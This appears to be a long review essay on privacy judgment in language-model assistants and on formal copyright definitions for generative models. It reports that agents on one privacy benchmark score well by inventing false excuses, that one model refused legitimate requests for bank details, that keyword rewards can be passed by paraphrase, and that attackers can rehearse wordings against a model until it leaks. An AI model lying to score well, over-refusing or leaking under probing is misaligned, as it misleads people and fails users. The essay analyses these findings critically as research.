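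The models were worse at identifying the secondary subjects, the other people the information concerned. Qwen2.5-72B identified them correctly only 61% to 64% of the time, depending on which model graded the answers, but it was right about whether sharing was appropriate more than 90% of the time. It could therefore judge the sharing correctly without identifying the people whose privacy was at stake.

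That result is less impressive than it looks because the correct answer was "no" in every scenario, so a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. IDP-Bench is a better test of whether models can identify the people involved than of whether they can tell proper sharing from improper. It also tests only models' answers, not their actions, and PrivacyLens showed how far the two can differ.

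### Tests of 2026 models

*Say Something Else* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 792 scenarios in which an agent writes a message for a user who wants to keep something secret. For example, a user who wants time off for a job interview asks the agent to write to their supervisor. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the secret from the whole conversation. The leakage score is 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for a guess in the right category.

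| Instruction to the agent | Leakage, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leakage, GPT-5.4 | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6.2 points |
| Leave the secret out | 0.16 | 0.21 | 8.3 points |
| Describe it more vaguely | 0.29 | 0.27 | 11.8 points |
| Replace it with a plausible alternative | 0.22 | 0.25 | 3.9 points |

Vague answers did worst, because they narrowed the possibilities and led to more questions. A test that stopped after the first message would not have shown this.

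Replacement gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness. With replacement, Alice's assistant might tell her employer that she has a dental appointment. The scoring rewards this lie if it sounds natural, although employees and employers also expect honesty from each other. An agent can therefore do well on a privacy test by breaking a norm that the test doesn't measure.

*BenchPreS* tested whether models apply a user's stored preferences only where they belong, and found that even leading models struggled to do so. The tests since 2023 differ too much to show how fast models are improving, but they do show that models from early 2026 still leaked secrets in ordinary messages. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may overstate how often the best current models fail.

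### Training a model to judge

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies. The first is a prompt telling the model to consider each personal detail before answering and to say whether sharing it would be necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. The second adds reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same task and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

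The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers generated 729 examples, 590 of them for training. They combined a type of message, an area of life such as healthcare or friendship, and one of three transmission principles (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 expanded each combination into a situation with a sender, a recipient, a subject and lists of required and restricted information. It then invented names, details and past conversations, and picked out a keyword for each piece of information.

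The reward for an answer is

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

or −1 if the answer breaks the required format. In one example, Emily Johnson wants to email a tutoring center. The required keywords are "Emily", "MATH201" and "integrals". The restricted ones are "123 Maple", "uncle" and "C-", which stand for her address, a family illness and her last exam result. Here is how the formula would score five possible emails:

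| Email | Reward |
|---|---|
| Includes all the required keywords and no others | 3/3 − 0/3 = 1 |
| Also mentions her uncle's health | 3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Also says that a relative is ill, without the word "uncle" | 3/3 − 0/3 = 1 |
| Includes everything | 3/3 − 3/3 = 0 |
| Includes nothing | 0/3 − 0/3 = 0 |

The reward gives total silence and total disclosure the same low score, which is sensible. But it gives full marks to the third email, which reveals the illness. The dissertation acknowledges that the keyword reward is coarse and suggests that a trained reward model or a language model with a scoring guide might do better.

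The researchers then tested the models on PrivacyLens, where GPT-4o graded helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each cell gives the result before any change, with the reasoning prompt, and after training.

| Model | Leakage | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 28.8%, 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3%, 44.8%, 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 21.3%, 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
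| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9%, 42.8%, 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

The reasoning prompt made Mistral much less helpful, and training restored its helpfulness while keeping most of the reduction in leaks. Llama's overall leakage hardly changed, but the leakage rate among its helpful answers fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. The benefits of training on invented emails and chats therefore carried over to longer tasks with tools, though the two Qwen models still leaked in about a third of cases.

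How well a model withholds restricted information while including what is required depends on how the two goals are weighted. Somebody has to choose those weights, as with the filter that weighs a leak against a blocked message. When restricted keywords counted four times as much as required ones, Qwen2.5 7B withheld all restricted information in 83% of the researchers' own test cases and included everything required in 69%. With the weights reversed, both figures were 72%. On ConfAIde's meeting summaries, training with equal weights reduced the share of summaries that revealed the secret from 80% to 30%, but the share that omitted needed information rose from 10% to 15%.

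Later training methods look more effective. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model had violated the norms for about 26% of details after 48 CIMemories tasks. Lan and colleagues' method reduced this to about 21%, and the paper's own method reduced it to under 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging context. For instance, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers would therefore need to repeat the privacy tests after updating a model, even for an unrelated purpose.

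### Looking for norms inside the model

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examines the internal activity of four open models to investigate whether models leak information because they don't recognize the norm or because they recognize it and don't follow it. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of scenarios that share the same information but differ in recipient and transmission principle. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist in one scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the other. The researchers recorded the numbers that each layer of the model computed for each scenario, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate proper flows from improper ones.

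The probe was almost perfect on these scenarios. But when Llama 3.1 8B played people who had been told a secret, it disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. Wang and colleagues conclude that models represent the norm but don't reliably act on it, which would help explain the gap PrivacyLens found.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model's internal activity contains enough information to separate the scenarios. A probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. Phrases like "dinner party" also make the invented pairs easy to separate. On ConfAIde, the probe scored at most 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

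The researchers next tried to change the models' behavior by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal activity while the model writes. They found separate directions for information type, recipient and transmission principle, and added all three:

h′ = h + α × (v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

Here h is a layer's activity, each v is one of the directions, and α sets the steering strength. At α = 1, Llama 3.1's leakage fell from 42.5% to 0.5% on the researchers' own scenarios and from 24.1% to zero on ConfAIde's third level. The method was less reliable on the older Llama 2, whose leakage on ConfAIde rose from 23.7% to 43.3%. Steering Llama 3.1 with any single direction at half strength more than doubled its leakage on ConfAIde.

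Steering also made the model useless for ordinary tasks. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, Llama 3.1's helpfulness fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible score, and to 1.04 with steering at half strength. Wang and colleagues call this loss manageable, but when a model this impaired doesn't reveal secrets, that shows little about its judgment.

Their measure of leakage is also flawed, because it must count some appropriate disclosures as leaks. Sharing was appropriate in half of the 200 scenarios, yet Llama 2 had a leakage rate of 52% before any steering. A rate near zero may therefore partly reflect the model withholding information it should have shared.

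### The right need and the wrong person

A judge of information flows has to decide whether the situation calls for the information and whether this particular person should receive it. Ebead and colleagues separated these two questions. Here are their four types of conversation, illustrated with their example of a buyer's home address, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's results across all the scenarios of each type.

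| Who asks | Is the address needed? | Proper response | Result for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper comparing laptops | No | Withhold | Always withheld |
| A courier's employee in the same discussion | No | Withhold | Mostly withheld |
| The retailer's marketing team, after a purchase | Yes | Withhold | Disclosed more often |
| The retailer's delivery team, after a purchase | Yes | Share | Always shared |

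All four models in the study sometimes disclosed information when the purpose was legitimate and the type of information was appropriate, but the wrong person asked for it. In one conversation, a billing office needed a student's bank details for a refund, and the student gave them to a fellow student. Disclosures occurred whether the researchers stated the requirement plainly, cited the refund regulations or stressed that the office could not send the refund without the details. In another conversation, an employee had given her marital status to the benefits desk. A colleague asked which status she had given, and she told him she was married.

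Personality also affected disclosure. Simulated people given memories of trusting others disclosed private information in discussions that didn't call for it. Those given skeptical memories disclosed less, but sometimes refused people who were entitled to the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to take part, even in a scenario where a university legitimately needed bank details to pay a stipend.

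The models played people, not assistants instructed to protect someone's data, so the study can't show how often a real assistant would make these mistakes. The scenarios also differed in ways other than need and recipient. Still, Alice's assistant could plausibly fail in the same way. If her company's benefits office needs to know about the divorce, the assistant might instead tell a manager who offers to pass the news along.

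### Verdicts that shift and rates that are not bounds

A model's judgment is most useful where no rule covers the case, as soon happens among Alice's friends. A model can consider each case individually and give a reason that Alice can read. It can also distinguish her lawyer's form from her employer's inbox without a table of every possible recipient, if it has enough information about the situation. Without that information, the error bound for filters applies to any model.

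The same flexibility makes verdicts unstable. Hussain and colleagues found that models' answers about shared information remained highly sensitive to wording. Unclear descriptions may be part of the cause. Yi et al. (2025, *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*) used models' explanations to find what was ambiguous in a situation, then clarified it. This improved precision (the share of flagged cases that were right) by up to 13.3% and recall (the share of relevant cases found) by up to 22.3%, and made verdicts less sensitive to wording. An assistant could similarly ask Alice what she wants her employer to know. But unclear descriptions can't explain why GPT-5 revealed different details in response to identical prompts.

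A model with a perfect benchmark score could still leak. If a model handled all 493 PrivacyLens cases without a leak, and those cases were a random sample of its future work, its true leak rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that wrote 1,000 sensitive messages a year would leak about six times. But the cases are not a random sample of future work. Microsoft's results changed when the same scenarios moved to live tools, and somebody who wants Alice's secret will look for a request that reveals it. Because a benchmark measures only what its testers tried, it provides no equivalent of differential privacy's limit on what such a person can learn from a release, whatever they try.

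Defenders of this approach can reply that human judgment has no formal bound either, and Alice trusted Bob without one. People also disagree about what is private, as the volunteers who redacted documents for RedactionBench did. If Alice would otherwise ask a busy human assistant to write the email, the fair comparison is between the model's error rate and the assistant's. CIMemories doesn't allow that comparison because it reports no leak rate for people who write the same messages. Models even have an advantage here, since a company can test one on thousands of awkward cases before it handles a real secret.

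The reply is a good reason not to demand a proof before using a model, but it leaves out some differences between a model and a person. A receptionist who gossips harms the patients of one clinic and may lose the job, while millions of people can depend on the same model and be exposed to the same mistakes. An attacker can also rehearse against a copy of the model until some wording works, then use that wording on everyone whose assistant runs on it. There is little reason to accept these risks for card numbers, where an exact rule works well. No such rule exists for deciding whether to mention a divorce, so Alice has to rely on somebody's judgment or on a model's.

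## Who supplies the norms

PIMENTO starts from an existing policy, and the logic of Barth and colleagues starts from statutes. Systems built on language models often do the same thing less formally. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) includes a prompt that gives an agent a list of general privacy norms for judging requests for a user's information. The prompt puts the user's partner, close friends, neighbors and "visitors in general" into one class of recipients with the same norms. If a norm lets that class hear about a divorce, an agent that applies it perfectly will tell a visitor as readily as a partner. Whoever writes the list has therefore decided who may hear about the divorce.

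### Laws, preferences and surveys

Statutes are the most convenient source of norms because they are public and written, and courts settle disputes about what they mean. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) point out in *Position* that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. A system that took its norms from statutes would allow the photograph and would apply the same rule to communities with different expectations.

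An assistant could easily collect a user's preferences and treat her as she wishes, but privacy norms also serve other people. For example, US rules require doctors to report certain communicable diseases, even if the patient objects. A system that followed each patient's preference would block those reports.

People who agree that the doctor should report can still disagree about whether the patient loses privacy. For Nissenbaum, the patient loses none, because the report is an appropriate flow of information. At a June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Sophia Wushanley suggested that privacy often does restrict the flow of information, and that other values can justify a loss of privacy (summarized in the symposium's report, PrivaCI 2026). Her description has a practical advantage, because recognizing the loss gives a reason to keep the doctor's report as narrow as possible.

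Surveys like those Nissenbaum ran with Martin capture more than one person's wishes, but the answers may still reflect habit or pressure. Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about the software their schools used. Most were comfortable with it collecting academic data, though about half were uneasy about device tracking and similar monitoring. Since students often can't refuse the software, their acceptance may be compliance rather than approval.

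Bilgesu Sumer made a similar argument about the general public at the previous year's symposium, saying that large technology companies have influenced people to expect privacy violations (PrivaCI, 2025). The evidence is mixed. In a survey of 598 people presented in 2026, those who felt more resigned about digital privacy rated flows of AI-generated inferences and predictions as less appropriate.

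### Norms by majority vote

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, turned survey answers directly into rules that a computer could enforce in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016). They used a template to generate questions about universities, such as whether a professor may share a student's grade with the student's teaching assistant if the assistant keeps it confidential. The template could produce about 28,000 questions, and experts shaped the result before anyone voted by helping to cut these to 1,411.

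The 451 respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The study was aimed at US residents aged 18 to 26 who were students or recent graduates. Each person answered 88 or 89 questions, and each question received about 30 answers. Respondents could choose "yes", "no" or one of three ways of saying that the question didn't make sense. The rule for turning answers into norms was

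approval score = "yes" answers / all answers

A norm counts as approved if its score passes a chosen threshold. Here are the results for two thresholds:

| Threshold | "Yes" passed | "No" passed | Neither passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 315 | 645 | 451 |
| At least 66% | 115 | 300 | 996 |

At the 50% threshold, the system treated all 1,096 questions outside the first column as disapproved. These included 451 with no majority either way, 36 of which had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. With so few answers per question, chance also affects the result. If 45% of all students would accept a flow, a majority of a random sample of 30 would still accept it about 23% of the time.

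The system then wrote each approved norm as a rule in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. The rules define one predicate:

allowed(context, sender, recipient, subject, attribute, transmission principle)

Separate facts record who holds which role, for example that Steve is a professor in a particular class. When someone proposes a flow, the program checks whether any rule allows it. The check always finishes, and no flow gets through without a rule that permits it. The program formally guarantees only that the flows it allows agree with the vote.

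Shvartzshnaider and colleagues used a theorem prover to look for conflicts among the votes. They first checked whether the approved rules ever permitted an information flow that respondents had disapproved. This never happened if each person had only one role. With realistic overlaps between roles, the rules failed to prevent 138 of the 1,096 disapproved flows. For instance, respondents had let professors share a test result with a TA but not with other students, and a TA may also be a student.

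They also looked for information that could reach someone through a series of approved steps but not directly, and found 59 such cases with the 66% threshold. For example, a TA could tell a professor about a struggling student's attendance, and the professor could tell the department chair, but only 17% of respondents would let the TA tell the chair directly. The researchers treat this as a possible mismatch between the rules and people's expectations, but it may equally be a sensible norm under which the professor decides whether the chair needs to know. Someone has to decide whether the conflict is a mistake, because the prover can only find it.

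Respondents' answers differed least from the adopted rules when the threshold was between 40% and 60%. That follows from arithmetic, since siding with the larger group on each question leaves the fewest people in disagreement, but it doesn't make the larger group right. If most students were happy for classmates to have their home addresses, a student hiding from a violent former partner would be outvoted. Some questions were also about professors and parents, but the study didn't set out to ask them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote Nissenbaum's own warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others".

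### Expert deliberation

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreement on norms may require deliberation among academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals. Experts can consider effects on people outside the survey and give reasons that others can examine. But these groups don't include patients or students, who would be subject to the norms.

Experts can also reason their way to a norm that nobody wants. Scholars of contextual integrity have compared search engines to public libraries, where a reader's history is confidential. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Diamantis replies that his local library required his driver's license to issue a card. By the same comparison, Google could demand identification before every search. He also expects that in court most of the experts would work for the highest bidder.

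### Nine studies of language models

In their 2025 review, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models against Nissenbaum's four theses:

| Thesis | Studies that followed it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 |
| The CI heuristic tests whether norms are legitimate | 0 |

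All nine studies used a stand-in for norms. Three relied largely on laws and policies, and three on survey answers or annotators, who in one case were some of the study's own authors. Two gave the model general instructions, such as to share only what helps with the task. The last counted leaks of private details such as names and places. None mentioned the heuristic, and three deliberately did not address whether norms are legitimate. The studies included the benchmarks ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench. A low leak rate on one of them means that the model's behavior matches that benchmark's stand-in for the norm.

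The 2016 study, with the same first author, would also fail the second test, because it turned approval rates directly into rules. If statutes, surveys and annotators are all inadequate, it isn't clear what evidence a researcher could collect to pass the test. The review calls for deliberation but doesn't describe a procedure for producing a usable list of norms.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu largely accept that researchers have to use a proxy, and that proxies do no harm if everyone knows what they are. They say that parts of the framework can be useful for checking legal compliance or measuring preferences, provided that researchers don't claim to preserve privacy as contextual integrity defines it. For example, an experiment can show that a system follows HIPAA in 95% of test cases, which is a useful claim that others can check, but it can't show that the system protects privacy in 95% of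 cases. This distinction helps careful readers more than users, who may see only the score in a company's advertising.

### Applying the heuristic to an assistant's memory

To assess the CI heuristic on a case, suppose Alice asks an AI assistant about a drug that she takes for panic attacks and that makes her drowsy in the mornings. A month later, she uses the same assistant to plan her working week, through an account her employer manages. The assistant retrieves the earlier conversation and writes "no meetings before ten because of medication" in a calendar that her colleagues can read.

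This flow breaks an established norm, since people expect what they say about their health to stay out of the office. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) notes that such a breach doesn't by itself make a practice morally objectionable. The heuristic then compares the new flow with the old arrangement at three levels.

The first level is about who gains and who loses. Alice gets a better schedule without having to explain herself, and the company that runs the assistant gets a more useful product. Her employer gains information it had no right to expect. Alice may lose her colleagues' confidence or a promotion, and the harm would fall mostly on people with health conditions they want to keep private.

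The second level covers wider values such as fairness and freedom. Employees with chronic illnesses would be more exposed to discrimination than their healthy colleagues. But they may benefit most from an assistant that plans around an illness, so fairness may also count in favor of the memory.

The third level concerns the purposes of healthcare and work. People who learn that their questions about symptoms can turn up at work may stop asking them, which works against the purpose of healthcare. The workplace gains little from this information, just as it gains little from knowing the reason for Alice's Thursday off.

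The analysis points to a compromise in which the assistant carries over the restriction on meetings but not the reason for it, and asks Alice before using anything else from her health conversations. The employer would have no access to the memory itself. This seems better than banning shared memory or allowing all of it, and no statute or majority vote would have led to it so directly.

The heuristic can't determine how many people would stop asking about symptoms, which is a factual question. Diamantis objects that the theory doesn't rank values or specify whether a context's own purposes outweigh general ones like efficiency or security. Someone who gave more weight to convenience could go through the same three levels and approve the original calendar entry.

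### How far people agree

*SkillPrivus* (2026) describes a tool that looks for privacy harms in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Three annotators judged whether movements of information were appropriate, and on average two of them agreed 83.4% of the time. Much of that agreement could be luck, because most of the movements were appropriate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

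Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' average kappa was 0.478, which implies that random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 68% of the time. The tool agreed with the annotators 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.346. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to borderline cases.

Annotators agreed more in *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.685. All of them had taken corporate privacy training and a tutorial on contextual integrity. This training may have helped them recognize office norms or taught them to give the same answers. Even with this level of agreement, the paper describes privacy norms as a distribution rather than a single truth.

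People seem to agree most on the clear cases. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a language model wrote lists of what an agent should protect or could share, and a human annotator accepted all but about ten of 337 entries. The annotator agreed that an agent introducing a new colleague shouldn't mention that the person is transgender, but was unsure about mentioning activities the colleague had recently organized. The annotator was also unsure how much a bank manager needs to know about a withdrawal and whether hotel staff should learn a guest's personal preferences. An engineer could reasonably treat the clear cases as settled and have the agent ask the user about the rest.

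What looks clear also depends on who is asked. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgments from 599 people in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English. The paper warns that an agent trained on their answers may give too little weight to the expectations of underrepresented users.

### Norms that change or don't exist yet

Nissenbaum's theory allows norms to change, and Diamantis thinks companies could exploit this. People notice and resist a sudden change in how a company uses their data, but they may not notice a long series of small ones. Once they are used to the result, it becomes the theory's norm for judging the next change.

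He expects courts to make this worse. If a judge wrongly stops a harmless practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again. But if a judge wrongly allows a harmful one, individuals can't alter it to force another hearing. People get used to the practice, and later judges start from the new norm.

Diamantis is predicting what courts would do, without evidence from them, and doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better. Defenders can also appeal to the fourth thesis, which lets people condemn a norm however familiar it has become. But the theory presumes in favor of established norms, so somebody first has to notice what has happened and argue against the norm. The 2016 system, by contrast, was designed to keep asking users questions and update its rules as their expectations changed. If a company wore those expectations down, the system would weaken its rules to match, and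 at every step it could prove that it was enforcing the current norms.

At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe suggested combining contextual integrity with data minimization, the GDPR principle that organizations should use only the data they need. This safeguard could constrain a company that manipulates people's expectations but can't show that it needs the data, or one that defines its needs so broadly that it violates people's expectations.

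Other flows are too new to have norms. Another 2026 presentation described a software engineer who starts a job with no guidance on whether to tell colleagues about using AI. The researchers surveyed 600 people about when such disclosure is appropriate. However, employees who admit to using AI may seem less competent, so they could be staying silent to avoid a penalty rather than to follow a norm of discretion. The symposium's report observes that while people are still negotiating a norm, it is hard to tell whether contextual integrity describes the norm or prescribes what it should be.

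### Purpose and a minimum of dignity

In *CA-CI*, Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) propose two additions for situations where norms are unsettled. The first makes purpose a sixth parameter, much as Datta had urged. In their example, employees use an AI assistant to summarize meetings and draft emails, and the company keeps the resulting data for security checks. The people running those checks later use the same data to infer employees' skills and productivity. The original five parameters can look unchanged, even though the tool employees used for their work is now being used to assess them.

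The second addition is a moral minimum that doesn't vary with context. It comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Roemmich and colleagues treat a minimum level of each as a transmission principle that applies everywhere. In symbols, a flow f is permissible if

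appropriate(f) ∧ c₁(f) ≥ t₁ ∧ … ∧ c₁₀(f) ≥ t₁₀

where each c is the level of one capability that the flow leaves people with, and each t is the minimum for it. An early version of the proposal, presented at the 2025 symposium, stressed that more of one capability can't make up for too little of another. A workplace health program couldn't justify humiliating employees by making them fitter.

In slides for a talk on the framework, Roemmich and colleagues apply it to the delivery company Foodinho. Customers rate deliveries so that the company can judge its service, and the company then uses the ratings to evaluate riders. They call the contextual norm for this second use ambiguous, so they turn to the minimum. Secret profiling weakens riders' practical reason and their control over their environment, because riders can't plan around or challenge a system they don't know about. Their proposed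 remedy includes telling riders about the evaluation and letting them contest it.

A fixed minimum handles gradual change well, since a practice that degrades people stays unacceptable after they get used to it. But Roemmich and colleagues don't give numerical values for the thresholds, and it is hard to see how anyone could. They discuss a safety system that detects tired workers, and ask whether supervisors might use its alerts to question a worker's commitment. An evaluator who knows the workplace has to answer that question and decide when a loss of respect amounts to a loss of dignity.

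The minimum also doesn't settle most everyday cases. Bob's message to Charlie probably leaves Alice above all ten thresholds, so whether he wronged her still depends on what friends owe each other.

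## Copyright and fairness: two other values given formal definitions

Copyright looks easier to formalize than the duties of friends because statutes and court decisions set its norms, and a program can compare a protected work's fixed text or image with a model's output. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. Similarity alone isn't enough because people can create the same work independently. In the Supreme Court's example, two poets who don't know of each other write identical poems, and both can copyright their poems.

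### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, express access by comparing a model with one that never saw the work. For each copyrighted work C, somebody chooses a "safe" model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every such work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

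Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. The same limit applies to any set of outputs, including the set of all outputs substantially similar to C. If the safe model would produce such an output by accident once in a trillion attempts, a model with k = 10 would do so at most about once in a billion.

The inequality resembles differential privacy but guarantees less. It limits only what the model outputs, so a model whose parameters contained the entire training set could satisfy it if it never reproduced any of it. It also allows small leaks of information, which can reveal a patient's diagnosis but may not infringe copyright, since US copyright doesn't protect names, titles or short phrases.

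Vyas and colleagues show how to build such a model from any ordinary training method, without adding noise:

1. Split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. For each prompt, give every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide these numbers by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Whichever half contains a work, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. Suppose there are only three possible outputs, and the first model has memorized one of them from a book in its half:

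| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from the book | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New passage A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| New passage B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The smaller probabilities add up to 0.6. Dividing them by 0.6 makes each output at most 1.67 times as likely as under either model, so k is log₂ 1.67, or about 0.74 bits. The less the two models agree, the smaller the total and the larger k.

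Nobody can list every possible text, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a more practical method. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data, rejects it if it is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under at least one of the half-models, and tries again. In their experiments on language and image models, quality did not fall significantly.

The copyright definition leaves two choices to other people. They must decide what value of k is acceptable, since the number of bits that make up protected content differs between a poem and a picture. They must also decide which model counts as safe, and for that they need to know which items in the training data share protected content.

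### Too strict and too lenient

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that such definitions, and differential privacy when developers use it for the same purpose, are too strict for copyright in some cases and too lenient in others.

The definitions are too strict because copyright lets people take much from protected works. In the example above, the construction removed a passage because only one half of the data could have led to it. It would also have removed a fact that only one book reports. The writer Jay Robert Nash had gathered evidence about the supposed death of the gangster John Dillinger, such as differences between Dillinger and the corpse. A court allowed the broadcaster CBS to draw heavily on his books because copyright doesn't protect facts. It doesn't protect ideas either, so Universal could film a quarrel between a Jewish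 father and an Irish father whose children marry, although a playwright had already told such a story.

This objection matters most for facts and ideas that appear in only one source, since both half-models can learn anything that is common in the data. It matters less for works whose copyright has expired because, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues accept, a developer can leave them off the list of protected works.

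Fair use is harder to accommodate. US courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, which makes infringement partly norm-dependent. When the rap group 2 Live Crew copied much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court accepted that a parody can be fair use. The same page from a novel might be lawful in a critic's review and unlawful in a rival edition, so a rule based only on the page's text can't classify both uses correctly.

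The definitions are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model through other works. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith authorized Andy Warhol to make one illustration from her portrait of the musician Prince, and he made 16. Any model trained on Warhol's pictures but not on her photograph would seem safe for the photograph, yet its outputs may copy her expression. If both halves of the data contain some of the pictures, the two models trained on them might each produce a copy with a probability of 0.4. The combined model would then produce a copy with the same probability and still have k = 0, the best possible score. Differential privacy failed to protect the information about Alice's divorce in much the same way, because Bob's message to Charlie contained it.

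The allowance for small leaks can also fail. Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that copying a very short phrase, such as "E.T. Phone Home", may be unlawful if it captures the heart of a work.

A natural repair is to choose safe models that have seen a work but use it only lawfully, for instance in parodies. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that if one work influences its own safe model, it must also influence the safe models for all the other works, because a model can stay close to two safe models only if they are close to each other. They still think measures like k could help courts apply vague standards more predictably or flag outputs for a closer look.

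### Cohen's clean room

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts these objections but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man, because nobody should govern all of copyright by a formula. Since no formula will match the law, "we must choose how to err." Cohen wants a condition sufficient to prevent infringement, even if it blocks some lawful outputs. Later work can loosen a condition that is too strict, while one that is too lenient doesn't prevent infringement. By contrast, Cohen and Nissim needed only a necessary condition for anonymity when they studied singling out, because they wanted to show that k-anonymity fails.

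Near access-freeness is too lenient even apart from Warhol's pictures, partly because it limits each answer separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt by flipping a fair coin, while a second model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. The second model gives each of its answers with probability 1, twice the safe model's 1/2, so it is 1-NAF. Yet a user who asks for every bit in turn recovers the whole dataset.

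The other weakness is in the splitting construction. Suppose a user asks for rhyming advice about making one's way in life. The first model always outputs Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and the second outputs it with probability one in a million. The construction takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, which is one in a million for this book and zero for everything else, and then divides by the total, so the book becomes certain. The theorem still holds, because k for this prompt is about 20 bits, but the user receives the entire book after supplying only its ideas.

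Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still protect people in many natural settings. But Cohen also discusses an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably obtained infringing images from a protected image generator. Their version of the protection differed from the original, so the result is good but not conclusive evidence that the protection is weak in practice.

Cohen's own definition covers everything a person does with a model on the way to a finished work. It takes its name from the clean rooms of reverse engineering, where a team builds a compatible product from a description of the original without seeing the original itself. The definition works like this:

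1. Choose a copyrighted work and remove from the training data every item that stems from it, including adaptations and parodies.
2. Train a model on the remaining data and imagine the user working with it. This is the clean room.
3. Call the user β-blameless if, whichever work was chosen, the probability that they produce something substantially similar to it, or to any other copyrighted work absent from the original data, is at most β.
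4. Call the training method (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies a copyrighted work with a probability of at most κ.

The user may own the books and know them well. The only requirement is that they would be unlikely to copy a work if they used a model that had never learned from it.

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. If the items stem from N copyrighted works in all, the risk is at most

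κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Removing the only item that draws on a given work produces a neighboring dataset, so differential privacy limits how much that item can raise the risk of copying the work. The formula adds up this risk over all N works, and the extra β covers works that no item in the dataset draws on.

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. Here is the resulting limit on the risk, ignoring δ:

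| Training | β = one in a million | β = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 works, ε = 1 | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| 200,000 works, ε = 5 | No useful limit | 3.0% |

For the second row, Cohen suggests that someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about one in a million, but the formula requires about three in a billion. However, the sum is pessimistic because a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat, and further assumptions could reduce it.

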